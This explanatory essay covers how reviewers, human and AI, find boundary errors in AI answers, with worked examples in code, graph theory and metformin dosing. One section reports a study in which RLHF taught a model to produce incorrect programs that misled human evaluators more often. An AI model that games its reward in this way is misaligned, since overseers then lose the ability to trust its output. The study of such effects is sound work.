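Code and mathematics are regular enough for reviewers to develop reliable intuitions, but a reviewer who passes an answer with a boundary error usually gets no feedback about it. Kahneman contrasted anaesthetists, who soon see the effects of what they do, with radiologists, who learn little about what they failed to spot. Most reviewers are closer to the radiologists. So an expert's feeling that something is wrong with an answer is probably worth following up, since it may come from a real case the expert remembers, but a feeling that the answer is fine deserves much less trust.

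### What happens when people review AI answers

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* compares how experts and a non-expert described errors in the same answers. Two researchers, one working on aircraft noise and the other on testing materials without damaging them, wrote 68 questions about their own papers. An AI system answered from the text of the papers, and the researchers commented on its answers. The researchers and the system's developer, a specialist in language technology, then labelled the errors. Of the 49 different labels they used, 20 were used by both the experts and the developer, 15 by the experts alone and 14 by the developer alone.

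One question was about the trial run of a set of microphones before regular use. The AI answer described a test in which 8 of 185 microphones needed replacing. An author of the paper called this accurate but incomplete, because it left out the main test, which came first and from which the team learned most of its lessons. The author labelled the omission an error of chronology. The developer also noticed a gap, using the labels "lacks detail" and "crucial information missing", but did not place it in the order of events.

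This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the developer was labelling the author's written comments and didn't have to find the gap alone. Another answer in the study shows more clearly why knowledge of the field matters. It correctly named four measurements of the microphones' performance but omitted the frequency and sound level at which the team had calibrated the microphones' sensitivity. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* reports that the experts considered the description inaccurate without those details, since the measured performance depends on them. A reader who doesn't know that would see four correct items and no reason to object.

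Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested people without medical training in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, published in NEJM AI in 2025. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the AI answers. Three hundred people then took part in three experiments, about 100 in each. In one experiment, participants judged answers without knowing who had written them. They rated 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers as valid, compared with 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers.

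One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might improve it, with no guarantee. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, and the treatment is a tube to drain it. The AI answer sounds suitably cautious to someone who doesn't know where the air comes from.

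Three ratings of "maybe" and one of "yes" were enough to put an answer in the low-accuracy group, so some of those answers were only doubtful, and the 87% is not the rate at which people accept wrong answers. The doctors' replies could also be terse and clumsily typed, which may explain why people marked them down. Still, the small gap between 95% and 87% suggests that laypeople had little ability to tell the better AI answers from the worse ones. In another of the experiments, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and their average confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

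#### An older experiment with programmers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested reviewers who did have relevant skills. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, judged programs that a model had written before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people approve of. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests.

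Before the training, 31.3% of their judgements were wrong. Afterwards, 45.7% were wrong, and they accepted 47.9% of the incorrect programs, up from 29.6%. The programs were correct barely more often than before.

The researchers didn't have enough human judgements of code to train on, so they used simple tests instead. A pilot study had shown that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This is likely to produce boundary errors, since a program can earn the full reward by handling only easy inputs. Incorrect programs from the original model typically failed the first test a student wrote, but after training, some incorrect programs passed all three to five of the student's tests.

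The students often looked first for familiar edge-case errors, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of these. Its code was also harder to read, so the students had to rely more on their tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for passing the full set of tests, its incorrect programs misled people far less often.

Wen and colleagues showed that general programming experience, a chance to run the code and ten minutes were not enough. They didn't compare reviewers of different skill, so their results can't show that experts would have done better. The model was also small and is now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

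### When something else can replace knowledge

A reviewer who has a reference answer often needs much less knowledge. Anyone given the full Gregorian leap-year rule can reject "divisible by 4", even if they have never thought about century years. When Agnoli and colleagues checked Google's AI Overviews, GPT-4.1 could look for harmful claims that physicians had listed in advance, so the check required medical knowledge only once for each question.

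A reference answer can have boundary errors of its own. Qiu and colleagues had a human expert write stronger tests for 142 of the HumanEval programming exercises. Those tests exposed errors in 11 of HumanEval's reference solutions and 4 in HumanEval+, a later version with more thorough tests. A reviewer who trusted those solutions could have failed a correct program because its output differed from theirs.

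A reviewer doesn't need knowledge of the field if they can run the code on every case and compare the results with a slower method that is certain to be right. A programmer who has never heard of Carmichael numbers can have a computer quickly compare the Fermat test with ordinary division for every number below a million. With base 2, the first disagreement comes at 341 and the next at 561. But nobody can check every 300-digit number, and there is no comparable test to run on advice about a drug.

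If the reviewer can try only some of the cases, choosing them again takes knowledge. Qiu and colleagues give the example of searching for a short piece of text inside a long one by checking each position in turn. On random text this is fast, because most positions fail at the first letter or two. But if the long text is a million a's and the short one is a thousand a's followed by a b, the program has to compare about a thousand letters at nearly every position, which takes about a billion comparisons instead of roughly a million. Earlier benchmarks had used a GPT model to write programs that generate test inputs. Qiu and colleagues found that these inputs were mostly random, so they couldn't expose slow methods of this kind.

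More time helps most, and can substitute for expertise, when everything the reviewer needs is on the page. In a second experiment by Wen and colleagues, people had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage. They chose wrongly 48.2% or 58.5% of the time, depending on how the researchers had trained the model that argued for one of the answers. Guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time. The correct answers had come from groups of three to five people who read the same passages without a time limit.

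Time helps a reviewer less if they don't know what to look for. A reviewer with a search engine could find out about Carmichael numbers in a minute, but only after thinking to ask whether any non-primes pass the Fermat test. The reviewer could also get that question from an AI model, and AI critics already outperform some human reviewers.

### When experts miss errors

Kahneman and Klein described professionals who have real skill at some of their tasks but little at others that seem closely related. Their examples include auditors, who may be good at judging hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, a number theorist who immediately thinks of 561 might approve a proof about plane graphs that leaves out the condition that the graph is connected. In OpenAI's study of its code-reviewing model CriticGPT, some of the contractors who checked code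 lacked knowledge of the software libraries the code used.

It's unclear how quickly an expert's advantage fades outside their specialty. The researchers in the expert schema study all judged answers about their own papers, but many reviewers work much further from what they know best.

Experts missed errors they had the knowledge to catch, even in answers about their own papers. After the work on the first 68 answers, ten more scientists and engineers each asked the AI system twelve questions about three of their own papers. They first commented freely on the answers, then went through a list of 34 questions about possible errors. In the free round, only one expert set out to check the citations. Another noticed a problem by chance, because the AI system had got that expert's own name wrong. When they used the list, eight reported invented citation details.

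The experts learned no new science between the two rounds. They had checked technical claims closely, as they would in a colleague's paper, but most weren't in the habit of doubting that a cited paper existed. They also had more time in the second round, which may explain part of the improvement. The AI system ran on a small open model, so current systems may invent fewer citations. But reviewers can also miss errors in any other detail that human authors usually get right.

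Knowing who wrote an answer can also affect an expert's judgement. Shekar and colleagues had physicians rate the AI answers and the doctors' answers for accuracy and completeness. Three physicians who knew who had written each answer gave the AI answers significantly lower marks. Six others, who didn't know, rated the AI's and the doctors' answers about the same. The two groups were different people, so knowing the source may not explain the whole difference. But the physicians who had originally sorted the AI answers into high and low accuracy also knew that an AI had written them, so some of the "low accuracy" answers may have been better than that rating suggests.

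## How to review an answer: conditions, boundary cases, counterexamples

When no known exception like 561 comes to mind, a reviewer can still search for one in a fixed order.

1. **Restate the claim with its "all", "always" or "if".** "Divide the sum by the length" becomes "For every list of numbers, the average is the sum divided by the length." Reviewers who skip this tend to judge the answer on whatever ordinary case they have in mind.
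2. **List the conditions the core relies on.** Dividing by the length needs a length other than zero. A common failure is to list only the conditions that the answer mentions, which are the ones the model has already thought of.
3. **Mark where each condition changes.** "Very large numbers" is too vague to test. The largest value a 32-bit integer can hold, 2,147,483,647, is a boundary.
4. **Choose cases on and beside each boundary.** Reviewers often pick comfortable cases in the middle instead.
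5. **Work out the right result independently.** Do this before reading the model's explanation. Someone who has just read a smooth argument will tend to check that each sentence follows from the last, and a forgotten condition isn't in any of the sentences. With a proof, the reviewer can at least decide which objects the theorem has to cover before reading how the proof handles them.
6. **Confirm that the case lies within the scope.** An answer about adults isn't wrong because it fails for a baby.
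7. **Record the counterexample.** Write down the case, what the answer gives for it, the right result and where that result comes from. Nobody can check a note that reads "fails on edge cases".

Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), who built a benchmark called REFUTE, define a claim as a set of conditions plus a proposition that should be true whenever the conditions hold. A counterexample meets all the conditions but makes the proposition false. For a claim of the form ∀x(Px → Qx), the reviewer needs an x that is P and not Q. An x that is neither P nor Q does not refute the claim, even if the answer handles it badly.

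### Equivalence partitioning and boundary value analysis

Software testers have standard methods for steps 3 and 4. One is equivalence partitioning, a form of partition testing that uses one test for each group of inputs a program should treat alike. Suppose a courier charges £3 for parcels up to 2 kg and £5 for heavier ones up to 20 kg, and refuses anything above that. In whole grams, the groups are zero or less (not a real weight), 1 to 2,000, 2,001 to 20,000, and over 20,000. A tester might try −5, 800, 9,000 and 25,000.

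A program that charges £3 for parcels *under* 2 kg will pass all four tests, because it is wrong only at exactly 2,000 grams. Typing < instead of ≤ is an easy mistake, and no test in the middle of a group will find it. Boundary value analysis therefore adds the values at the edges of the groups, here 0 and 1, 2,000 and 2,001, and 20,000 and 20,001.

Reviewers need to draw their groups of test cases from the field as well as from the answer. A reviewer who tests only the edges of the leap-year rule "divisible by 4", such as 2027 and 2028, will miss the century years.

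Another way to find groups is to start from the possible outputs. In an example from *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), a method for generating tests for programming problems, a program must turn a number n into m by multiplying by 2 and 3, using as few steps as possible, or print −1 if that can't be done. There are two kinds of output, so the method uses two input generators. One generator produces impossible cases by picking a random m larger than n and subtracting 1 from m if n can reach it.

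Subtracting 1 from m nearly always makes the case impossible, because a number one less than a multiple of n isn't itself a multiple of n. But every whole number is a multiple of 1, so this method for making edge cases has an edge case of its own at n = 1. If n is 1 and m is 9, subtracting 1 gives 8, which is 2 × 2 × 2, so the "impossible" case takes three steps. The method also fails for n = 1 when m is 2, 3 or 4. With numbers up to 500 million, a random generator will hardly ever pick n = 1, so the flaw does little harm.

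Some evidence suggests that deliberately chosen inputs find more bugs than random ones. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026), five AI coding agents wrote test inputs for 106 problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site. Each agent saw only the problem and one correct solution, and in this comparison could use 50 inputs per problem. On programs that the site had rejected, the agents' tests exposed between 91.9% and 93.2% of the logic bugs, compared with 93.6% for the site's own tests. The same number of random inputs scored 10.9 percentage points lower than the site's tests. Random testing did fairly well because many wrong programs fail on a lot of inputs, which is less true of programs with boundary errors.

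Prose has groups too, though they are harder to see. Words such as "over", "at least", "up to" and "between" mark a boundary when used with a number. Words such as "adult", "recent" and "resident" also mark boundaries, but the reviewer has to find out where they lie.

When a condition has no numbers in it, no case is literally next to the boundary, but a reviewer can still change one fact at a time. For example, the answer "A spoken contract is binding" is right in England for the sale of a car but wrong for the sale of a house. If the house is instead leased for three years, starting at once and at a market rent, a spoken agreement is enough again, but it isn't enough for a four-year lease.

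### Code: a file path

A user asks for a Python function that opens the file at a given path only if the file is inside the directory /safedir. The answer converts the path to an absolute one, which starts from the top of the file system, and checks that its text begins with "/safedir". The example comes from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's study of its code-reviewing model.

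Restated, the claim is that for every path, the function opens the file only if the file is inside /safedir. The claim relies on two conditions: any path that begins with "/safedir" must belong to that directory, and the text of the path must show where the file really is.

Whether a path belongs to the directory depends on the character after "/safedir". A slash means the path leads into the directory, while a letter or an underscore means it leads to a different directory with a longer name. So the cases to try are "/safedir/keys.txt" and "/safedir_private/keys.txt". The function opens both because both begin with "/safedir", but the second file is outside the directory, which makes it a counterexample.

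The AI critic in the study flagged this problem and recommended Python's commonpath function or "a more robust method". commonpath compares whole directory names instead of single letters. Given "/safedir/keys.txt" and "/safedir", it returns "/safedir". Given "/safedir_private/keys.txt" and "/safedir", it returns only "/", so the code under review can refuse the file.

But commonpath also works only on the text of the path. A symbolic link is a directory entry that points to another file, and a program that opens the link gets that file. If /safedir/report.txt is a link to /safedir_private/keys.txt, commonpath returns "/safedir" and the function opens the private file. The critic's comment mentioned symbolic links, but the repair it named doesn't protect against them. The function has to resolve the path with realpath, which follows links to the file's true location, before it calls commonpath.

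| Path requested | Where the file is | Starts with "/safedir" | commonpath | realpath, then commonpath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /safedir/keys.txt | Inside | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| /safedir/../keys.txt | Outside | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| /safedir_private/keys.txt | Outside | **Opens** | Refuses | Refuses |
| /safedir/report.txt (a link) | Outside | **Opens** | **Opens** | Refuses |

The path with two dots, which mean "go up one directory", causes no trouble because converting a path to an absolute one removes them.

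The request ruled out every file outside the directory, and the private file is outside it, so the restriction applies to the link. This is true even if an administrator put the link there on purpose so that users could read that one file from elsewhere.

The version with realpath needs testing as well. If /safedir is a link to /data/safe, realpath turns "/safedir/keys.txt" into "/data/safe/keys.txt". That path shares only "/" with "/safedir", so the function refuses every file it ought to open. Resolving the directory too fixes this. Someone could also replace the file with a link in the short gap between the check and the opening of the file. Whether that is in scope depends on who else can write to the directory, so the reviewer may have to ask.

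### Mathematics: the dual of a plane graph

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by lines, called edges. A plane graph is a graph drawn on a flat surface with no edges crossing. The drawing divides the surface into regions called faces, including the unbounded region outside. The dual graph has one vertex in each face and one edge for each original edge. Each new edge crosses its original edge and joins the vertices in the faces on either side.

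Suppose an AI answer includes the claim "The dual of the dual of a plane graph is the original graph." A triangle has 3 vertices, 3 edges and 2 faces, so its dual has 2 vertices joined by 3 edges. Those edges divide the surface into 3 faces, so the dual of the dual has 3 vertices and 3 edges, and it is the triangle again. The claim also holds for squares and cubes.

The claim covers any plane graph, so the reviewer should consider the different forms a plane graph can take. It can have two edges between the same vertices, a vertex with no edges, or more than one separate piece. For the number of pieces, the boundary is between one and two. Two triangles joined by a single edge form one piece, and removing that edge leaves two, so the reviewer can test the claim on both sides of the boundary.

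| | Vertices | Edges | Faces | Vertices of dual | Edges of dual | Faces of dual | Vertices of double dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined triangles | 6 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Separate triangles | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, gives the number of faces in the dual. It holds for any plane graph in one piece, and a dual is always in one piece because you can get from any face to any other by crossing edges. The dual of the two separate triangles has 3 vertices and 6 edges, so F = 2 − 3 + 6 = 5. The double dual is two triangles that share a corner, with 5 vertices where the original had 6, so the claim is false.

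A reviewer can go wrong at step 5 by using Euler's formula, as the answer did, to count the faces of the two separate triangles. The formula gives 2 − 6 + 6 = 2 faces, but the drawing has 3. With 2 faces, the dual would have 2 vertices and 6 edges, so the formula would give it 6 faces. The double dual would then have 6 vertices, and the false claim would appear to be true. The reviewer's calculation depends on the same hidden condition as the answer. The reviewer can avoid this by drawing the triangles and counting the faces.

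For a graph in c pieces, the correct formula is V − E + F = 1 + c. The dual has F vertices and E edges, so it has 2 − F + E faces. Substituting F = 1 + c − V + E gives

2 − (1 + c − V + E) + E = V + 1 − c.

The double dual therefore has c − 1 fewer vertices than the original graph. The count is right only when c = 1, so the missing condition is that the graph is connected. The proofs in *QEDBENCH* were missing the same condition.

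Two vertices with no edges are an even smaller counterexample. This graph has one face, so its dual and double dual are each a single vertex. But someone defending the answer could dismiss this case as too degenerate to count more easily than they could dismiss two triangles. The reviewer should still check the question first, because some courses assume throughout that graphs are connected, and then neither case is in scope.

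### Medicine: starting metformin

A doctor asks how to begin drug treatment for type 2 diabetes, and a model replies, "Start metformin at 500 mg twice a day with meals and increase the dose gradually." The dose is right for an adult. But the answer gives no exceptions, so it applies to every patient starting treatment, and it depends on the patient's kidneys working well enough to clear the drug. If they don't, lactic acid can build up in the blood, which can be fatal.

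Doctors measure kidney function by eGFR, an estimate of how much blood the kidneys filter, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. Lower numbers mean worse kidney function. A current US label, RemedyRepack's *Metformin Hydrochloride tablets, for oral use* (2026), has boundaries at 30 and 45, so the reviewer tests the answer at each of those values and just below it.

| eGFR | Starting metformin | Already taking it |
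|---|---|---|
| 29 | Do not use | Stop |
| 30 | Not recommended | Weigh benefits against risks |
| 44 | Not recommended | Weigh benefits against risks |
| 45 | Unclear | No change for kidney function |

The model's advice is wrong at eGFR values of 29, 30 and 44. A reviewer who tried only 29 would probably suggest adding "unless eGFR is below 30", which would leave the answer wrong for everyone from 30 to 44.

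The metformin label is ambiguous at an eGFR of exactly 45. It doesn't recommend starting the drug in patients "between 30 to 45", which may or may not include 45. The "below 45" threshold for patients already taking metformin suggests that 45 is acceptable, but it belongs to a different rule. The reviewer shouldn't record 45 as a counterexample, and can use 44 and 46 instead. The label is also unclear about age 65. Its full warning lists being 65 or older as a risk factor, while its summary of that warning lists being over 65.

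These boundaries date from 2016, when the US drug regulator reviewed the evidence and widened the use of metformin (FDA, 2016). It also had manufacturers replace a simpler blood test, creatinine, with eGFR. An answer that rules out metformin for anyone with reduced kidney function is therefore also wrong, because it would deny the drug to a patient with an eGFR of 50. A reviewer relying on a textbook from before 2016 could easily miss this error.

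Testing eGFR values of 29, 30, 44 and 45 misses another boundary at 60. Under the same FDA notice, patients with an eGFR between 30 and 60 should stop metformin at or before a scan that uses an iodine-based contrast dye. Their doctor should retest their kidneys 48 hours after the scan and restart the drug if kidney function is stable. A patient at 50 can start metformin but should stop it for such a scan. The boundary at 60 matters only if there is a scan, so a reviewer who varies only eGFR won't find it.

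The label sets limits by age as well as by kidney function. The maximum daily dose is 2,550 mg for adults but 2,000 mg for children, and the label covers children only from the age of 10.

If the doctor had asked about a 50-year-old with an eGFR of 90 and no other illness, the model's short reply would have been fine. But the question was general, and the label calls for an eGFR test before anyone starts the drug.

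### False counterexamples

A reviewer can also report an error that isn't there. Xie and colleagues found many such false errors when they used their agents' tests to look for bugs in 20,375 programs that AtCoder had accepted. The tests from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, led to 729 repeatable failures.

The researchers treated the output that eight accepted solutions agreed on as correct, then compared it with the output of up to 80 other accepted programs. In 125 of the 729 failures, most of those programs agreed with the program that had been marked wrong, so the researchers no longer counted it as a failure. All but two of the 125 came from a single problem. Another 15 failures were only rounding differences, which left 589 real bugs.

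So eight solutions that agree can still be wrong. The researchers' last check was closer to step 5. An AI model wrote new solutions to the problems without seeing the expected outputs. Where the fault was a wrong output, it also didn't see the program said to be faulty. The results matched the expected output for all 589.

Across all five agents, Xie and colleagues confirmed bugs in 906 programs and dropped 1,094 others because they failed only on inputs the problem didn't allow. For example, if a problem specifies a graph without cycles, failing on a graph with a cycle is not a bug.

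Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake about scope, by dismissing a strange case that the question allows. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) guarded against both mistakes in *CodeHacker*. Their AI agent builds inputs that make programs fail, and a separate checker program confirms that the inputs are allowed. Before using the checker, the agent tested it on forbidden inputs that it should reject and on odd but legal ones that it should accept, such as a size of 1 or a value of 0. A human reviewer can similarly ask which strange cases the question includes and which ordinary-looking ones it excludes.

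In mathematics, the wording of a claim can cover more than its author meant. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave GPT models 200 conjectures from recent papers, and the models proposed counterexamples to 70 of them. Some refuted only the literal wording, although the instructions had told the models to read each conjecture as its authors intended. One of these was the trivial group, which has a single element. Another was a graph with a single vertex, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample".

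If specialists would all take the missing condition for granted, it is fair to call the wording incomplete rather than the idea false. But a student may not know the convention. For that reader, the same omission can be a real boundary error, because the answer covers cases the student has no reason to exclude.

Jenne and colleagues also give some support for keeping a list of standard cases to try. They had the models classify the counterexamples that passed a check by another run of the same model. The models classified about 60% of those from the first two rounds as examples a specialist would have on such a list. No experts confirmed the classifications or the counterexamples, so the figure is rough.

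False counterexamples also do harm when someone acts on them. In *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), models repaired faulty programs less well when given a test that failed to expose the fault than when given no test.

Recording the case, as step 7 requires, also exposes a reviewer who rejects everything. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes two sets of 479 and 1,046 wrong programs from the benchmark UOJ-Bench. Such a reviewer would score perfectly on both sets without finding any failing inputs.

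### How well AI models build counterexamples

REFUTE tests this skill directly. Sinha and colleagues collected wrong programs from recent programming contests, each of which a person had already broken with a failing input. A model receives the problem and the wrong program, and has to write code that produces a failing input. The benchmark then runs the code to check whether the input is allowed and whether the program fails on it.

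OpenAI's o3-mini had the best score, about 9%, although Sinha and colleagues estimated that it could solve almost half of the same problems from scratch. Showing o3-mini a correct program didn't raise its score, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 8.0% to 3.4% when it was shown one.

A correct program did help when the computer could run it. In one version of the test, the model wrote a generator of random inputs and a simple program intended to be correct, then searched for an input on which the simple program and the faulty one disagreed. Some of the simple programs were wrong, which made the search unreliable. Replacing them with a correct program raised DeepSeek V3's success rate from 4.0% to 15.1%.

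Newer models do far better on other sets of programs. In *VIBEPASS*, twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, tried to expose bugs in 173 programs written by AI. They knew that each program had a bug, and had to supply an input and the correct output for it. On average, 86% of the inputs were valid, 64% exposed the bug, and 61% exposed it and had the right output. Opus 4.6 did best, with 79.8%. Most failures therefore came from failing to guess where the program would go wrong (steps 2 to 4), and few from getting the wrong result at step 5.

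A reviewer usually doesn't know whether an answer contains a bug. When the models had to decide that for themselves first, their average success fell from 61% to 50%. Finding the fault in someone else's answer is also a different skill from producing a correct one. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92% of the underlying problems but exposed only 48% of the bugs in this setting, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 58% of the problems and exposed 70% of the bugs.

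In *CodeHacker*, DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of the programs that had passed one group of tests but failed a stricter one. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, it broke 23.8%.

The 9% and 80% results, a year apart, aren't directly comparable. Every program in *VIBEPASS* already failed at least a tenth of the official tests, so failing inputs weren't rare, and Shi and colleagues let their agent run code and try again after a failure. Models have probably improved, since the newer ones are much stronger in general, but none of these studies ran old and new models on the same programs or included the strongest models of late 2026.

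### When to stop

A reviewer who only has to pass or fail an answer can stop at the first confirmed counterexample within the scope. A reviewer who has to correct the answer needs to keep testing until they know where the boundary is, or they will wrongly add only a single exception such as "unless eGFR is below 30".

If no counterexample turns up, a reviewer can reasonably stop after testing a case on each side of every listed condition's boundary, provided another search for conditions finds only ones that can't fail within the scope. Ten conditions with two cases each make 20 checks. Testing every combination of the ten would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which is too many to do by hand. Combinations are therefore worth testing only where there is reason to think two conditions affect each other, as kidney function and a contrast scan do.

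If a reviewer can name a boundary case but can't work out the right result for it, more time on the same answer is unlikely to help. The reviewer should send the case to a specialist, with a note of what result the answer gives and why that result looks doubtful.

A reviewer may also run out of time before finishing the list. They should then write down which cases they tried and which conditions they left untested. "No error found for adults with an eGFR of 46 or above; children and contrast scans not checked" is more useful than "correct", because the next reviewer knows where to start.

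## How to decide whether a boundary error matters

A confirmed counterexample proves that an answer is wrong in at least one case. The reviewer still has to decide whether to reject the answer, correct it or let it stand, and many real errors aren't worth anyone's time. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent searched 100 popular Python packages for bugs and wrote 984 reports. The researchers reviewed 50 of the better-scoring reports by hand. They judged 28 to be real bugs but would have reported only 16 to the maintainers.

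The decision depends on whether the question covers the case, how likely the case is, how bad the result would be, and whether the reader could notice the error.

### Scope, likelihood, harm and notice

Scope is the first thing to check, because a strange result outside the scope isn't an error. In one case, the agent reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter often returned a date that wasn't a Sunday when the Julian calendar was selected. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the Julian and Gregorian calendars differ. For 2024 the Julian date is April 22, which is a Sunday in the Julian calendar but a Monday in the Gregorian one, which Python uses to work out weekdays. The maintainers agreed that this was confusing, so a reviewer could fairly ask for a clearer explanation without calling the result wrong.

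For cases within the scope, the reviewer has to weigh likelihood against harm. Suppose a model writes a payment program for an online shop, and a reviewer finds two errors. Receipts drop a final zero, so £3.50 appears as "£3.5". This affects about one payment in ten. The program also charges the customer twice if the connection fails at the wrong moment, which happens once in 10,000 payments.

Over 100,000 payments, that makes 10,000 odd-looking receipts and 10 double charges. If each receipt puzzles a customer for two seconds, the receipts take up about 5.6 hours in total. If each double charge takes two hours to sort out, the double charges take up 20 hours. Double charges are a thousand times rarer but take up more than three times as much time. Even this comparison makes the receipts look worse than they are, because customers are unlikely to miss two seconds.

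Ready-made severity weights can give the opposite result. In their medical benchmark NOHARM, Wu and colleagues weight mild, moderate and severe errors 1, 8 and 24. If the receipts count as mild and the double charge as severe, the receipts score 1 × 1/10 = 0.1 and the double charge 24 × 1/10,000 = 0.0024, so the receipts look about 40 times worse. But Wu and colleagues chose those weights because they gave a stable ranking of AI models, without measuring how much worse severe harm is than mild harm. A reviewer who borrows the weights may therefore badly underrate rare disasters.

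Very dangerous failures seem to be a small share of the total. *GDPval* (2025), which compared AI models with human professionals on real work tasks, had experts rate the cases where GPT-5's work had lost to a human's. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic" (roughly 3% were "catastrophic"). The "catastrophic" category included a wrong diagnosis.

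An error does less damage if the reader will notice it. When the range-reading function crashes on "-3-5", its user can see that something is wrong. When the paging function returns two real items for page −1, its user gets no sign of an error. Silent errors are common. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reported 180 bugs in databases, compilers and other large programs. Only 24 were crashes, uncaught errors or hangs. The other 156 were wrong results, which a user would recognise only if they knew the right ones.

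Omissions are just as hard to notice because, as Wu and colleagues point out, an incomplete medical answer looks the same as a complete one. Who reads the answer also matters. A doctor may well test a patient's kidney function before prescribing metformin even if the answer doesn't mention it, but the patient has no reason to think of it.

Sometimes correcting an error would do more harm than leaving it. Excel wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, and Microsoft has deliberately not fixed this. A fix would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by one day and break compatibility with other programs, while the error affects only a few very old dates. This reasoning rarely applies to a new AI answer, because nobody has built anything on it yet and the correction may take only a few words.

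### When a comment is worth making

Reporting an error has a cost too, since someone has to check the report. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for this, which guided the design of OpenAI's AI code reviewer. The value of a comment is

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking it takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 15. If p is the probability that the comment is correct, its value in minutes is

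60p − 10 − 15(1 − p) = 75p − 25,

which is zero when p is one third. A reviewer who is 50% sure should speak up, for an average gain of 12.5 minutes. One who is only 20% sure should investigate further or keep quiet, because the comment would lose 10 minutes on average.

An estimate of the time a comment would save has to account for how likely the problem is. A saving of 60 minutes could come from preventing a one-hour problem that is certain to happen, or a 100-hour problem that has a 1% chance of happening. If a correct comment would save a full 100 hours, the break-even probability drops to about 0.4%, and even a faint suspicion is worth passing on. If it would save only 8 minutes, it isn't worth making even when it is certainly right, because checking it takes 10. Trębacz and colleagues' example of a comment not worth making is one that points out a typo in a comment in someone's personal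 research notebook.

Some real bugs aren't worth reporting, and the same time estimates show why this matters. In the sample that Maaz and colleagues reviewed, 56% of the reports were real bugs. If all of those saved time, the average report would save 17 minutes. But if only the 32% worth reporting save time and the rest count as false alarms, the average report loses a minute. Sorting the reports first helps a lot. Of the 21 that got top marks on a later ranking rubric, 17 were both real and worth reporting, so the average report in that group would save about 36 minutes.

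A reviewer can also improve a comment before making it by finding an exact case that anyone can run. This might make the comment almost certainly correct and cut the checking time from 10 minutes to 2, which would raise the comment's value from 12.5 minutes to nearly 58.

This balance between false alarms and missed errors suits comments that go to a busy person. Trębacz and colleagues accept many more false alarms from the automatic checks they use while training a model, because missing an error is the bigger worry there.

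### What different scores do to one missing condition

Many reviewers have to give a score as well as a comment. Suppose they are scoring two replies about starting metformin, and a good reply should include the starting dose and instructions to increase it gradually, take it with meals, and get a kidney test. One reply leaves out the kidney test, which could be fatal for someone whose kidneys are failing, and the other leaves out the advice about meals, which might lead to an upset stomach.

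| Way of scoring | Kidney test missing | Meals missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, with all four points required | Fail | Fail |
| Partial credit, one mark per point | 3 out of 4 | 3 out of 4 |
| Separate severity ratings | One severe omission | One mild omission |

Only the severity ratings show which reply is dangerous. Pass-or-fail scoring is at least safe here, because a correct dose can't make up for a missing kidney test. Equal partial credit is the worst of the three, because a dangerous reply can score 3 out of 4 and look decent.

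The wording of a criterion can change a score even when the answer stays the same. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) took physician-written criteria that each combined several requirements, split them into separate items and regraded the same AI answers. Splitting criteria that required "all of the following" raised scores by 18.9 percentage points in the affected conversations, because an answer missing one requirement now got credit for the others. Splitting those that required "at least one of the following" lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, depending on the model and the grader. The ranking of six models didn't change.

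Dixit and Hosseini avoid calling the split version more accurate. If a doctor wrote "all of the following" because a drug is dangerous without a particular test, an answer that recommends the drug alone shouldn't get half the marks.

#### The QEDBench scale

A scale can also take into account how much of the answer depends on the missing condition. *QEDBENCH* gives its expert graders six steps for marking a proof:

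| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Complete and correct |
| 0.9 | Correct apart from one oversight, such as leaving out a small edge case |
| 0.75 | One small mistake or wrong assumption that doesn't affect the rest |
| 0.5 | Several small mistakes, or a medium-sized one that affects other parts of the proof |
| 0.25 | Many small mistakes, or a large early one that ruins what follows |
| 0 | Completely wrong, missing, or a proof of something else |

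A proof passes if it scores 0.9 or above. A single missing condition can fit the description of 0.9, 0.75 or 0.5, so the proof may pass or fail. For one algorithms problem, the graders' rubric gives 0.9 to a proof that divides n points into halves without mentioning odd n, as long as the argument still works after rounding. But a human expert gave only 0.5 to proofs about plane graphs that never assume the graph is connected, even though the whole construction depends on that assumption. An AI critic gave one of these proofs 0.9.

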